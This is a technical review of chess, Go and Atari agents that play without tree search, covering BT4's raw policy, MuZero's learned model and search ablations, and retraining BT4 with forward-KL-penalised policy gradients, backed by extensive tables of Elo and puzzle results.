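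Average agreement with the engine understates how much this matters. In another of these experiments, the network that predicted the best move agreed with Stockfish on 56.7% of moves in ordinary games, and the network that valued positions agreed on 58.5%. In puzzles, where a single move decides the game, the first network solved 65.7% and the second 77.5%. The gap between them was under two percentage points in ordinary games but nearly twelve in puzzles, which supports the suspicion from Go that a small number of critical positions produces much of the Elo gap.

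Miłosz and colleagues analysed a puzzle in which the policy and value heads of a Leela network favour different moves. The solution is a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three. The policy head ranks the sacrifice only third, so the raw policy fails the puzzle. Choosing the move with the highest value would solve it, because the value head rates the position after the sacrifice as a certain win and the positions after the alternatives at 62% or less. The researchers show six positions where the policy fails, and in five of them the value head rates the winning move well above the policy's top move. They chose the six from puzzles that the network later learned to solve, so the proportion may not hold for its failures in general.

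A value lookup can be as slow as a search. Leela's took as long per move as its 400-visit search and was 440 points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues ran the lookup's evaluations one after another, whereas the search presumably handled many positions at once.

### BT4

The strongest published results for a raw policy in chess come from a later Leela network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. In every layer, each square draws information from the others, and the network adjusts the strength of these links depending on the position. One part of the network may link squares along the paths of many different pieces in an opening, but mainly along the king's paths in an endgame. The policy head scores a move by matching its starting square with its destination.

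The version that Monroe and colleagues tested for playing strength has 191 million parameters and 15 layers. It was trained on self-play games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move, and it learned from the share of search visits each move received and from the game results. Miłosz and colleagues identify it as BT4, which the Leela project has released, because the dimensions match and both solve 93.5% of the same 10,000 puzzles.

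Monroe and colleagues played 200 games between each pair of players, all without tree search. The margins are 36 to 40 points.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT4, raw policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| BT4, value lookup | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Older Leela network, raw policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Older Leela network, value lookup | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
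| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

With one evaluation, BT4 is 75 points ahead of a transformer that uses more than fifty times as much computation per move. The error margins are wide enough that the lead could be small, but BT4 clearly needs much less computation. The value lookup again beats the raw policy, but only by 92 points, and it uses twenty times as much computation.

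The older Leela network is convolutional, meaning that each of its layers combines information only from neighbouring squares. It has about as many parameters as BT4, so the lead of 278 points comes mostly from the design and the training. (Ruoss and colleagues describe the Leela network in their own tournament as convolutional too. Miłosz and colleagues list a network of the same name, depth and width as a transformer, which fits its much higher rating of 2,292.)

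Monroe and colleagues also compared the two networks with search, in three matches of 2,000 games. BT4 won by 105 to 112 Elo points, well under half its lead without search. Elo differences with and without search are probably not comparable, because about half of the games with search were drawn, and frequent draws keep rating differences small even when one player chooses better moves. The matches also gave both networks equal time instead of equal visits. If the differences were comparable, the gap between raw policy and search would be roughly 170 points smaller for BT4 than for the other network, whereas in KataGo the gap hardly changes. Monroe and colleagues did not rate BT4 with search on the table's scale, so its amortization gap is unknown.

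Miłosz and colleagues found that BT4's raw policy solved 93.9% of a larger set of 100,000 puzzles, and 60% of 20,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2,400 or more. It chose the wrong move in 6,840 (3%) of the 231,739 positions in the 100,000-puzzle set. In 71% of those errors, the right move was its second choice.

### Mates of increasing length

In a "mate in four", the player to move can force checkmate within four moves whatever the opponent does. A program can prove this by checking every defence, so errors in such positions can be measured against perfect play, not just against a stronger engine's evaluation. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4's raw policy on 20,000 positions for each mate length from one to four moves, and on 4,465 positions for mates in five. The network evaluates each position afresh and must preserve the forced mate with every move.

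These scores overstate the difficulty of long mates, because a mate in five gives the network five chances to go wrong. A rough correction is possible. Once the network has found the first move of a mate in four, it faces a mate in three. If A(N) is the share of mates in N that it plays out correctly, the share in which it finds the first move is about

f(N) ≈ A(N) / A(N − 1)

| Length of mate | Every move right, A(N) | First move right, f(N) |
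|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The correction assumes that a mate in three reached from a mate in four is about as hard as one from the test set, which may not be true. But the number of moves alone can't explain the pattern. If the network found every move as reliably as it finds the first move of a mate in two, it would complete about 94% of mates in five, but it misses the first move in about a quarter of them.

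A mate in five involves nine single moves, five by the attacker and four by the defender, and the attacker needs an answer to every defence. BT4 has the same 15 layers to find it as it has to find a mate in one. The decline with mate length would be expected if a single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of calculation.

The decline is gradual, though, and BT4 finds the first move in most mates in five. A network that could calculate exactly three moves ahead would do well on mates in three and badly on mates in four. BT4 probably finds these first moves because many of them are checks or sacrifices that resemble others in its training games. It can recognise such a move as promising without working out the whole mate.

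Direct evidence that depth is the limiting factor is mixed. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small transformer while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Accuracy on puzzles was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with sixteen and 80% with thirty-two. The drop at four layers suggests that some of these training runs went badly. More layers helped up to a point, but each layer also became narrower, so the experiment does not show what extra depth would do at a constant width. Poor labels are unlikely to be the limiting factor, because giving Stockfish ten times as long to label the training positions did not help.

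Some of the shortfall comes from the training rather than the architecture. Miłosz and colleagues briefly retrained BT4 on games played without search, which raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81% with the same 15 layers. How much more accurate the network could become without changing its architecture is unknown.

BT4 can also miss a mate in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White's queen, protected by a bishop, can give mate by capturing a pawn next to the black king. The policy head gives the mate a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. So the network can recognise this mate, but the presence of an irrelevant pawn was enough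 to make it prefer another move.

The mistake may matter little in a game, since training rewards winning but not winning quickly, and the pawn capture may win as well. Search would correct it almost immediately, because a move with a prior of 28.8% gets visited very early, and the rules identify the resulting position as checkmate without the value network.

### How strong is "grandmaster-level"?

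Ruoss and colleagues describe their largest transformer's play as grandmaster-level, and Lin and colleagues say the same of BT4's. Ruoss and colleagues base their claim on the transformer's rating of 2,895 from 174 games against humans on Lichess. These were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The same transformer was rated 2,299 in the engine tournament.

The tournament figure depends on the transformer's Lichess rating. A tournament determines only the differences between players' ratings, so Ruoss and colleagues had to fix one rating to place the whole scale. They used the transformer's Lichess rating of 2,299, which came from 228 games, almost all against other programs. The gap of nearly 600 points is therefore between the transformer's ratings against human and computer opponents on the same website. Monroe and colleagues fixed their scale at the same point. BT4's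 rating of 2,374 ± 37 therefore puts it about 75 points above the transformer in play between engines, but that rating alone can't show how BT4 would do against people.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap:

- Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups of players form nearly separate pools, and a rating in one may not mean the same as in the other.
- People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. The transformer is bad at finishing won games, because it rates many winning moves at close to 100% and may switch between plans.
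- It makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that a single blunder explained most of its losses to programs.

The transformer's weakness in finishing games also qualifies the claim that it plays without search. On Lichess, when its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. This affects only positions that are already won, but the transformer could otherwise let some of them end in a draw.

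Miłosz and colleagues describe these networks as playing at up to master strength and avoid the word "grandmaster". They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings. They write that, as of August 2026, nobody had tested any of these networks at classical time controls, which give each player hours instead of minutes. The only reported games against a human outside online blitz were five exhibition games against a player rated 2,100.

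The time control matters because the grandmaster title requires, among other things, a rating of 2,500 in slow games played over the board. A person with two hours can check for tactical mistakes they would miss in blitz. The raw policy gains nothing from the extra time because it plays after one evaluation, so its rating against humans would probably fall in classical chess. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a network without search can beat very strong players at blitz.

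### Unfamiliar boards

A chess network without search could play well because the positions it faces resemble its training data. Memory of exact positions does not explain the results of Ruoss and colleagues, whose largest transformer solved 95% of their puzzles although only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training set. But both the puzzles and the training positions come from Lichess games, so even the new positions resemble those the network trained on.

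Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, is a harder test. It uses the normal pieces and rules of movement but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest transformer on Lichess, where it had a blitz rating of 2,054 against programs in ordinary chess. In Chess960 it could still play a recognisable game, but its rating was 1,539, which is 515 points lower. Part of the difference may come from the ratings, since Lichess rates Chess960 separately. The study did not test the larger transformers or a player with search on Chess960, so it shows that the small network transfers poorly but not how much of the loss search would recover.

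The ability to choose legal moves declines less than playing strength. A transformer trained to predict Stockfish's best move had to choose among 1,968 move codes, most of them illegal in any given position. It had learned the rules only from examples of good moves, but it chose a legal move in 99.5% of positions from ordinary games and 99.6% of puzzle positions. Ruoss and colleagues did not report the rate of legal moves for Chess960.

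How well a network plays rare positions depends heavily on the mix of positions in its training data. In their main experiments, Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates, so that the opening position counted no more than a position that had occurred once. When they trained a small transformer on positions as often as they occur in real games, its accuracy on puzzles was 50%, compared with 83% for the same architecture trained without duplicates and with the same teacher. The network trained with duplicates spent much of its training on common openings and saw fewer different positions. Its lower accuracy fits Trudeau and Bowling's argument that AlphaZero's raw policy is weak in positions its self-play games seldom reach.

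## MuZero: removing search from a system that plans with a learned model

AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela search with the exact rules of their game. When the search tries a move, program code works out the new position, lists the legal replies and detects the end of the game. MuZero's search instead uses a learned model that predicts the consequences of each action, so MuZero can also play Atari games without being given their rules. Only the search uses this model, so turning off the search also leaves part of MuZero's network unused.

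### Three learned functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions:

1. The representation function h turns the player's recent observations into an array of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Go it receives the last 8 board positions, and in Atari the last 32 screen images and actions.
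2. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). It does the job of AlphaZero's policy and value heads.
3. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the predicted immediate reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).

The search starts from the root hidden state s⁰ and moves down the tree much as AlphaZero's does. When it reaches an untried action, it calls the dynamics function g once to get a new hidden state and the prediction function f once to evaluate that state. It then passes the predicted rewards along the path, plus the value at its end, back up the tree. Playing from the raw policy without search requires only f and the representation function h, which produces s⁰.

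Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, computes s⁰ at its start, and feeds g the next five actions that MuZero actually played. This gives six hidden states, and the loss adds up the errors at all of them:

loss = Σ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to 5

The three terms compare the predicted reward with the real reward u, the predicted value with a target z, and the predicted move probabilities with π, the share of search visits each move received. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, z is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate ten steps later, with later amounts counting slightly less.

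The loss does not compare hidden states with the real next screen or board. The model can therefore ignore screen decorations that never affect the score, and its hidden states don't have to represent the game in a form that a person would recognise.

MuZero checks which moves are legal only for the current position, not deeper in the tree. Its search does not recognise finished games and always uses the network's predicted value. A search with the rules of chess would find the mate in one that BT4's raw policy missed, but MuZero's search would find it only if the network predicted the right value for the hidden state that follows. MuZero's search and network can therefore share errors about the rules.

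In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although each evaluation used 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's search tree stores useful computation, because the dynamics function g continues from the previous hidden state while AlphaZero's network starts again from the board. A hidden state five moves down the tree has passed through 96 blocks, but the raw policy uses only the first 16.

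### Search at play time in Go and Atari

MuZero trained on Go with 800 visits per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested the trained program with searches of up to 10 seconds, or roughly 80,000 visits at the same speed. Its strength kept rising and matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. They also tested one network at several stages of training with different amounts of search. The gain from longer searches was large and persisted throughout training, as it does in KataGo.

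In Atari, search made much less difference. The researchers trained MuZero on 57 games with 50 visits per action and measured its scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a human tester. As the number of visits increased, the mean score rose slightly until about 100 visits, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. A single visit, equivalent to playing the raw policy, gave good results.

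The mean is a poor summary of 57 such different games. MuZero's mean was 4,999%, but ten games account for about 61% of the total, including Time Pilot at 28,487% and Assault at 27,665%. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The mean could therefore stay flat as search increases even if more search helps or hurts in individual games. Schrittwieser and colleagues examined Ms. Pacman separately and found that search beat the raw policy at every stage of training, although by much less than in Go.

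"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that search helps less in Atari than in Go because the learned model is less accurate in Atari. Go has fixed rules and a fully visible board. In Ms. Pacman, the ghosts become edible for a while, and the last few screen images may not show when that will end.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation by letting trained MuZero agents search in the real game simulator instead of the learned model. With 625 visits, the Ms. Pacman score more than doubled, though some of that gain may be unfair because a copy of the running game contains the hidden ghost timer. Across the seven tasks tested, the median gain over ordinary MuZero was only about two percentage points. An inaccurate model may limit search in Ms. Pacman, but it does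 not explain why search adds so little in most of the other tasks.

Differences between the games probably explain much of the rest. Go offers up to 362 moves per turn, compared with at most 18 actions in Atari. MuZero picks an Atari action every four frames, or fifteen times a second, so a search fifteen actions deep looks only one second ahead. An Atari player can often make up for a poor action a moment later, but a losing move in Go stays on the board and a strong opponent exploits it. Slightly better actions raise an Atari score only slightly, whereas small advantages add up over a long game of Go and produce a larger difference in Elo.

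### Has the policy internalised the search?

Schrittwieser and colleagues infer from the good results with one visit that "the raw policy has learned to internalise the benefits of search". A high score without search is compatible with this, but it would also occur in a game that never required looking ahead. Comparing raw policies trained with and without search would distinguish the two explanations.

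Schrittwieser and colleagues made one such comparison in Ms. Pacman. They replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, and removed search. The resulting agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. This supports their view, but the experiment also changed the network's outputs and the form of the loss, so the lack of search may not explain the whole difference. The lasting gap in Ms. Pacman also shows that the raw policy had not learned everything the search could find.

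A policy can learn which actions a search usually selects without comparing any continuations itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that one agent does search internally. The agent, which has no separate search procedure, solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. In levels designed so that the obvious first push is a mistake, extra "thinking steps" let it extend its planned route backwards from the end of a corridor and discover the problem before acting. MuZero's raw policy cannot use extra time in this way, and its Atari scores alone don't show how it chooses actions.

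### Search for learning and search for playing

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes background planning, which uses a model to improve the policy during training, from decision-time planning, which uses it to choose the next action. MuZero does both with the same search. Hamrick and colleagues separated the two uses by switching off the search when it produces training targets, when it chooses actions during training, and when it chooses actions in the final test.

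The experiments used eight tasks. Hero and Ms. Pacman are Atari games, and Minipacman is a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 9×9 Go, the opponent was the program Pachi with 10,000 evaluations per move. The other three are simulated control tasks: balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. The full system used 10 to 150 visits per action, depending on the task.

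The table gives median scores over repeated training runs, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. None of the three versions shown uses search during the test.

| Task | Search does both in training | Search makes targets only | Search chooses training actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
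| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

A baseline that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and otherwise acted from the raw policy, had a median score of 46.7. Full search during training added about 44 points, and search at test time added about 10 more. These raw policies all use the same kind of network and play in the same way, so comparing them gives better evidence than the Q-learning experiment that the network internalises search. Most of the benefit of search in these tasks ends up in the policy network's weights.

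Sokoban is the clearest example of a task that needs search more for learning than for playing. With one-step targets, the agent solved no levels, even though a full search chose its training actions. With full search throughout training, the raw policy solved 85% of levels. In Acrobot, the agent needed search to choose its actions during training. The task gives a reward only when the pendulum is nearly upright, and the agent that learned from search targets but acted without search never learned to get there, because it rarely reached the situations it needed to learn from.

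The median understates the importance of search at play time in some tasks. Without search, the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203, and the win rate in Go fell from 72% to 40%, a drop of about 235 Elo points. In Sokoban, the raw policy left 15% of levels unsolved, five times the 3% left unsolved with search, even though its score of 88 seems close to full strength.

The scores for play without search are probably somewhat too low, because Hamrick and colleagues sampled each action from the raw policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. An occasional unlikely action may do little harm in Ms. Pacman, but it could topple a balanced pendulum or ruin a Sokoban level. The experiments don't show how much of the gap between play with and without search this explains.

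The search used to train the policy can also be quite shallow. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the raw policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but reduced it in Minipacman. The number of visits affected performance in every task, and too many visits reduced it in several.

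### More search in unfamiliar situations

If search during play supplies knowledge that the network lacks, more search should help most in situations the network was not trained for. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 search visits, then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, the gains were larger, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores still levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes directly, because perfect knowledge of what happens next could not make up for poor judgement of which situations are good.

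Another experiment shows that MuZero's search depends heavily on the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy network's prior and then takes the one with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed in every task they tested, even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five visits only compares estimated values one move ahead, and it did much worse than the policy network without search.

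In chess, by contrast, the value lookup is stronger than the raw policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that MuZero's value estimates are worst after actions that the policy rarely takes, because training seldom visits the resulting states. A lookup that examines every action is then likely to choose one whose value the network has overestimated. Sokoban may be particularly prone to this because a wasted step often loses only a little time, so the true values of neighbouring actions can be close together and a small error can reverse their order.

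### Where the learned model is accurate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the accuracy of the model itself. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the total reward in the real environment with the total that the model predicted:

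error = | Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏ uᵏ |, for k = 0 to h − 1

Here r is the real reward, u is the predicted reward, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. For the agent's own way of playing, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with their length, even within the five or ten steps the model was trained on.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to play a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A search using such a model is unlikely to find the better policy, because the model does not predict that that policy would get more reward.

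To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search in the learned model and in the real environment, with and without the policy network's priors. They replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model so that learned values would not affect the results. Without priors, search in the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With priors and enough visits, it beat the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the real environment did. It never beat the raw policy in Breakout.

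So in MuZero, the policy network's priors direct visits to promising moves, as in AlphaZero, and also keep the search among actions whose consequences the model predicts well. To overrule the network's first choice, as the search did with move C in the worked example, MuZero also needs its model to predict the new move's consequences well, but the agent has seldom played such moves. Search with a learned model is therefore better suited to refining what the policy already does than to finding moves the agent has never played.

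This seems to conflict with the results in Go, where MuZero searched a hundred times longer than in training without falling behind AlphaZero. But those searches used the priors throughout, so they could stay close to the kinds of moves MuZero was trained on. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test search without priors in Go, and He and colleagues studied much simpler tasks, so it is still unknown how well the Go model predicts the consequences of unusual moves.

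A model's average error is a weak guide to how well an agent can plan with it, because not all errors affect play. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the dynamics function becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but concluded that planning can correct many of the resulting errors. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compared planning agents whose models had similar total error. The agent completed a task that involved picking up a key in 97% of attempts when the errors affected only irrelevant details, but never picked up the key when they affected relevant ones.

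More training may not remove the harmful errors. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss, as normally used, does not always lead to the correct model and value function, and they proposed a correction.

### Related experiments from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Hamrick and colleagues' three-way ablation on a newer MuZero-style system, but two papers from 2026 examine parts of the same question. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares versions of tree search in two tests. In the first, each agent learns and plays with the same version. In the second, all the versions run on a single set of trained networks, so differences can come only from search during play. The paper also reports that the networks' errors vary more in estimating the value of an action than the value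 of a state.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for MRS.Q, an agent that controls simulated robots. With only two value functions (networks that estimate future reward), MRS.Q scored 4,425 on a humanoid task, compared with 10,526 for the standard version. On a two-legged walker it scored 1,028, compared with 5,699, but on a cheetah there was no clear difference. MRS.Q is not a version of MuZero, and these scores are averages of only five training runs. Still, the drops on the humanoid and the walker agree with the breadth-first experiments, in which unreliable value estimates ruined the search even with a perfect simulator.

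## Retraining a chess network to play without search

Miłosz and colleagues retrained the Leela network BT4 on games in which it played without search, using one evaluation per move, and it gained at most about 17 Elo points. BT4 had originally learned to predict the share of visits a search would give each move. That training may weaken its play without search, but if it were the main reason for the gap between its play with and without search, retraining should have made it much stronger.

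### Wrong targets and wrong positions

According to Miłosz and colleagues, when a network is trained to play without search by imitating a search, visit shares are the wrong target and games played with search supply the wrong positions.

The target mismatch combines two problems with different remedies. Visit shares are a noisy record of what the search found, and even a perfect record would show the best move for a player who also searches on later turns. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* proposes a cleaner target, which Frankston and Howard describe as the move probabilities that make every move's search score equal. This removes some of the noise, but the target still favors moves that are best when a search chooses the later ones.

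In an earlier experiment, *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) trained simple linear policies on the search's value estimates instead of its visit shares. Without search, these policies beat the ones that imitated visit shares, by a wide margin in many of the board games. But under the training objective, the policy chooses one move and a search chooses all the others, so the improvement probably came from removing the search's exploration, not from preparing the policy to play alone.

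The standard remedy for the position mismatch is to let the network play and have the teacher label the positions it reaches. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tried this in 9×9 Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their teacher was a tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network. They first trained a network on 100,000 positions from games played by a shorter search, then added three batches of 100,000 positions from the network's own games. The added data raised its rating by 120 points, though some of that gain may come from having four times as much data.

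The final Hex network won 87 of 162 games against the search it imitated, so the gap between them had essentially disappeared. Imitation can evidently produce a raw policy as strong as its teacher when the teacher is weak and stays the same. In AlphaZero-style training, by contrast, the teacher is a search that improves whenever the network does.

Anthony and colleagues also found that visit shares are a better training target than the search's chosen move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so training can concentrate on positions where the choice matters more.

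### Self-play with one evaluation per move

Miłosz and colleagues started from a copy of BT4 and ran 1,024 games in parallel. At each training step, the network evaluated the current position in every game, sampled a move from its own probabilities and played it. The researchers then updated the weights once, using all 1,024 positions. After 2,000 steps, the network had trained on about 2.05 million positions. The researchers began the first games with up to 60 moves per side sampled from the original BT4, so that the games were spread over all stages of play.

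The value head supplies the training signal. Let v(s) be its expected score for the player to move, meaning the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. A move a that leads from position s to s′ has the advantage

A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

If the player expects 0.60 before the move and the opponent expects 0.30 after it, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. When a move ends the game, the actual result replaces 1 − v(s′). The network then adjusts its weights to reduce

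loss = −A(s, a) log π(a) + β · D(π₀ ‖ π) + 0.2 · value loss

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the original BT4's policy, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀. The first term is a policy gradient, which makes a sampled move more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. The last term trains the value head to agree with its own evaluation one move later.

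This signal does not fully remove the target mismatch. BT4's value head learned from games played with search, so at first the advantages largely measure how good a move is for a player who searches. The results of the new games directly affect only the final moves, and they change the evaluation of earlier positions gradually. After a run of 2,000 steps, the value head may still largely assume that the player searches.

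### A penalty for dropping promising moves

A policy gradient learns only from moves that the policy actually plays. If a good move's probability falls to nearly zero, the network stops playing it and cannot discover its value. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. It favours every legal move, including the hopeless ones. Miłosz and colleagues instead used BT4's original probabilities to decide which moves to keep:

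D(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) ln( π₀(a) / π(a) )

This is the "forward" Kullback–Leibler divergence. The "reverse" divergence, D(π ‖ π₀), swaps the two policies and is the usual choice when reinforcement learning adjusts language models. Suppose that the original probabilities of moves A, B and C are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as in the earlier worked example. Three possible new policies give these values, in nats:

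| New probabilities of A, B, C | Forward, D(π₀ ‖ π) | Reverse, D(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Reducing C's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 more than doubles the forward penalty but hardly changes the reverse penalty, which weights each move by its new probability. At 0.0001, the forward penalty pushes C's raw score back up about 140 times as strongly as the reverse penalty does, even if the network never plays C. In the last row, C becomes the top choice. The forward penalty for this change is smaller than for nearly eliminating C, which is useful if C turns out to be the best move.

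### Puzzle accuracy and playing strength

Miłosz and colleagues compared the forward penalty with the reverse penalty, the entropy bonus and no penalty. They trained each version with two ways of sampling moves. "Fixed" sampling drew moves from the network's ordinary probabilities. "Adaptive" sampling gave more weight to the network's top move as the value head's prediction of the result became more certain, so that decided games ended quickly.

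In the final tests, every network played its most probable move. The margins are about 0.15 points for all puzzles and 0.7 points for hard ones (those rated at least 2,400 for difficulty). Elo changes are relative to the original BT4.

| Training | Sampling | All puzzles | Hard puzzles | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | – | 93.85% | 60.0% | 0 |
| No penalty | adaptive | 94.06% | 60.5% | +9.8 ± 8.2 |
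| No penalty | fixed | 94.04% | 60.8% | −0.5 ± 8.3 |
| Entropy bonus | adaptive | 94.90% | 62.3% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Entropy bonus | fixed | 94.00% | 60.5% | +6.6 ± 8.2 |
| Reverse penalty | adaptive | 94.83% | 62.7% | +16.2 ± 8.3 |
| Reverse penalty | fixed | 94.78% | 62.5% | +9.6 ± 8.2 |
| Forward penalty | adaptive | 94.87% | 62.7% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Forward penalty | fixed | 94.72% | 62.2% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
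| Puzzle solutions only | – | 96.80% | 68.0% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

With the forward penalty and adaptive sampling, the network failed about one-sixth fewer puzzles than the original. On forced mates in four from a test set by Lin and colleagues, its accuracy rose from 77.2% ± 0.6 to 81.4% ± 0.5. These improvements are well outside the margins of error.

The gain in playing strength is much less certain. The version with the largest gain, 16.6 points, did not have the best tactical results. In 1,000 games against the original BT4, it scored 52%, while the reverse-penalty version with adaptive sampling scored 54.5%. The results therefore don't show that the forward penalty produces a stronger player than the reverse penalty.

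The gain is even less certain because Miłosz and colleagues tried more than thirty combinations of penalty, strength and sampling, and the highest of that many ratings is probably partly due to luck. They trained each combination only once, so the error margins account for chance in the test games but not for differences between training runs.

The penalties affected how much probability the networks kept on correct moves. For each hard puzzle, Miłosz and colleagues calculated the chance of sampling the whole solution from each network's probabilities, then took the geometric mean across puzzles. It was 0.199 for the original BT4, 0.236 with the forward penalty, 0.178 with the reverse penalty and 0.010 with no penalty, all for adaptive sampling. From the starting position, the network trained without a penalty put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of four moves. It was still about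 as strong as the others when playing its top move, so this collapse would not have been visible from ratings alone.

### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

The network in the last row of the table trained for the same 2,000 steps, but on puzzle solutions instead of its own games. The researchers removed the test puzzles from its training set. This network made by far the largest gain on puzzles, but in 1,000 games against the original BT4 it won only 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

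Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss of strength to the position mismatch, since the puzzles did not come from the network's own play. That is plausible, but nearly every puzzle contains a decisive move, so the network may also have learned to play as though a tactic were always available. The control shows that training on the wrong positions can greatly weaken a network, but not how much of that harm comes from the milder mismatch between games with and without search.

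It also shows that puzzle accuracy is a poor proxy for playing strength. Researchers who study how chess networks work internally rely heavily on puzzles, but a change that helps a network solve more of them may not make it a better player.

### Which mistakes the retraining fixed

After retraining with the forward penalty and adaptive sampling, the network found the right move in 1,595 (23%) of the 6,840 puzzle positions that the original BT4 had got wrong. Success depended strongly on how much probability the original network had given that move:

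| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.05 | 390 | none |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | about 21% |
| over 0.30 | 2,208 | about 41% |

In nearly nine in ten of the failures that retraining fixed, BT4 had already ranked the right move second. Such cases made up 71% of all failures, and retraining fixed 29% of them. It fixed 11% of the failures where the right move had ranked third and about 5% where it had ranked fourth or fifth. It fixed none of the 186 where the right move had ranked sixth or lower.

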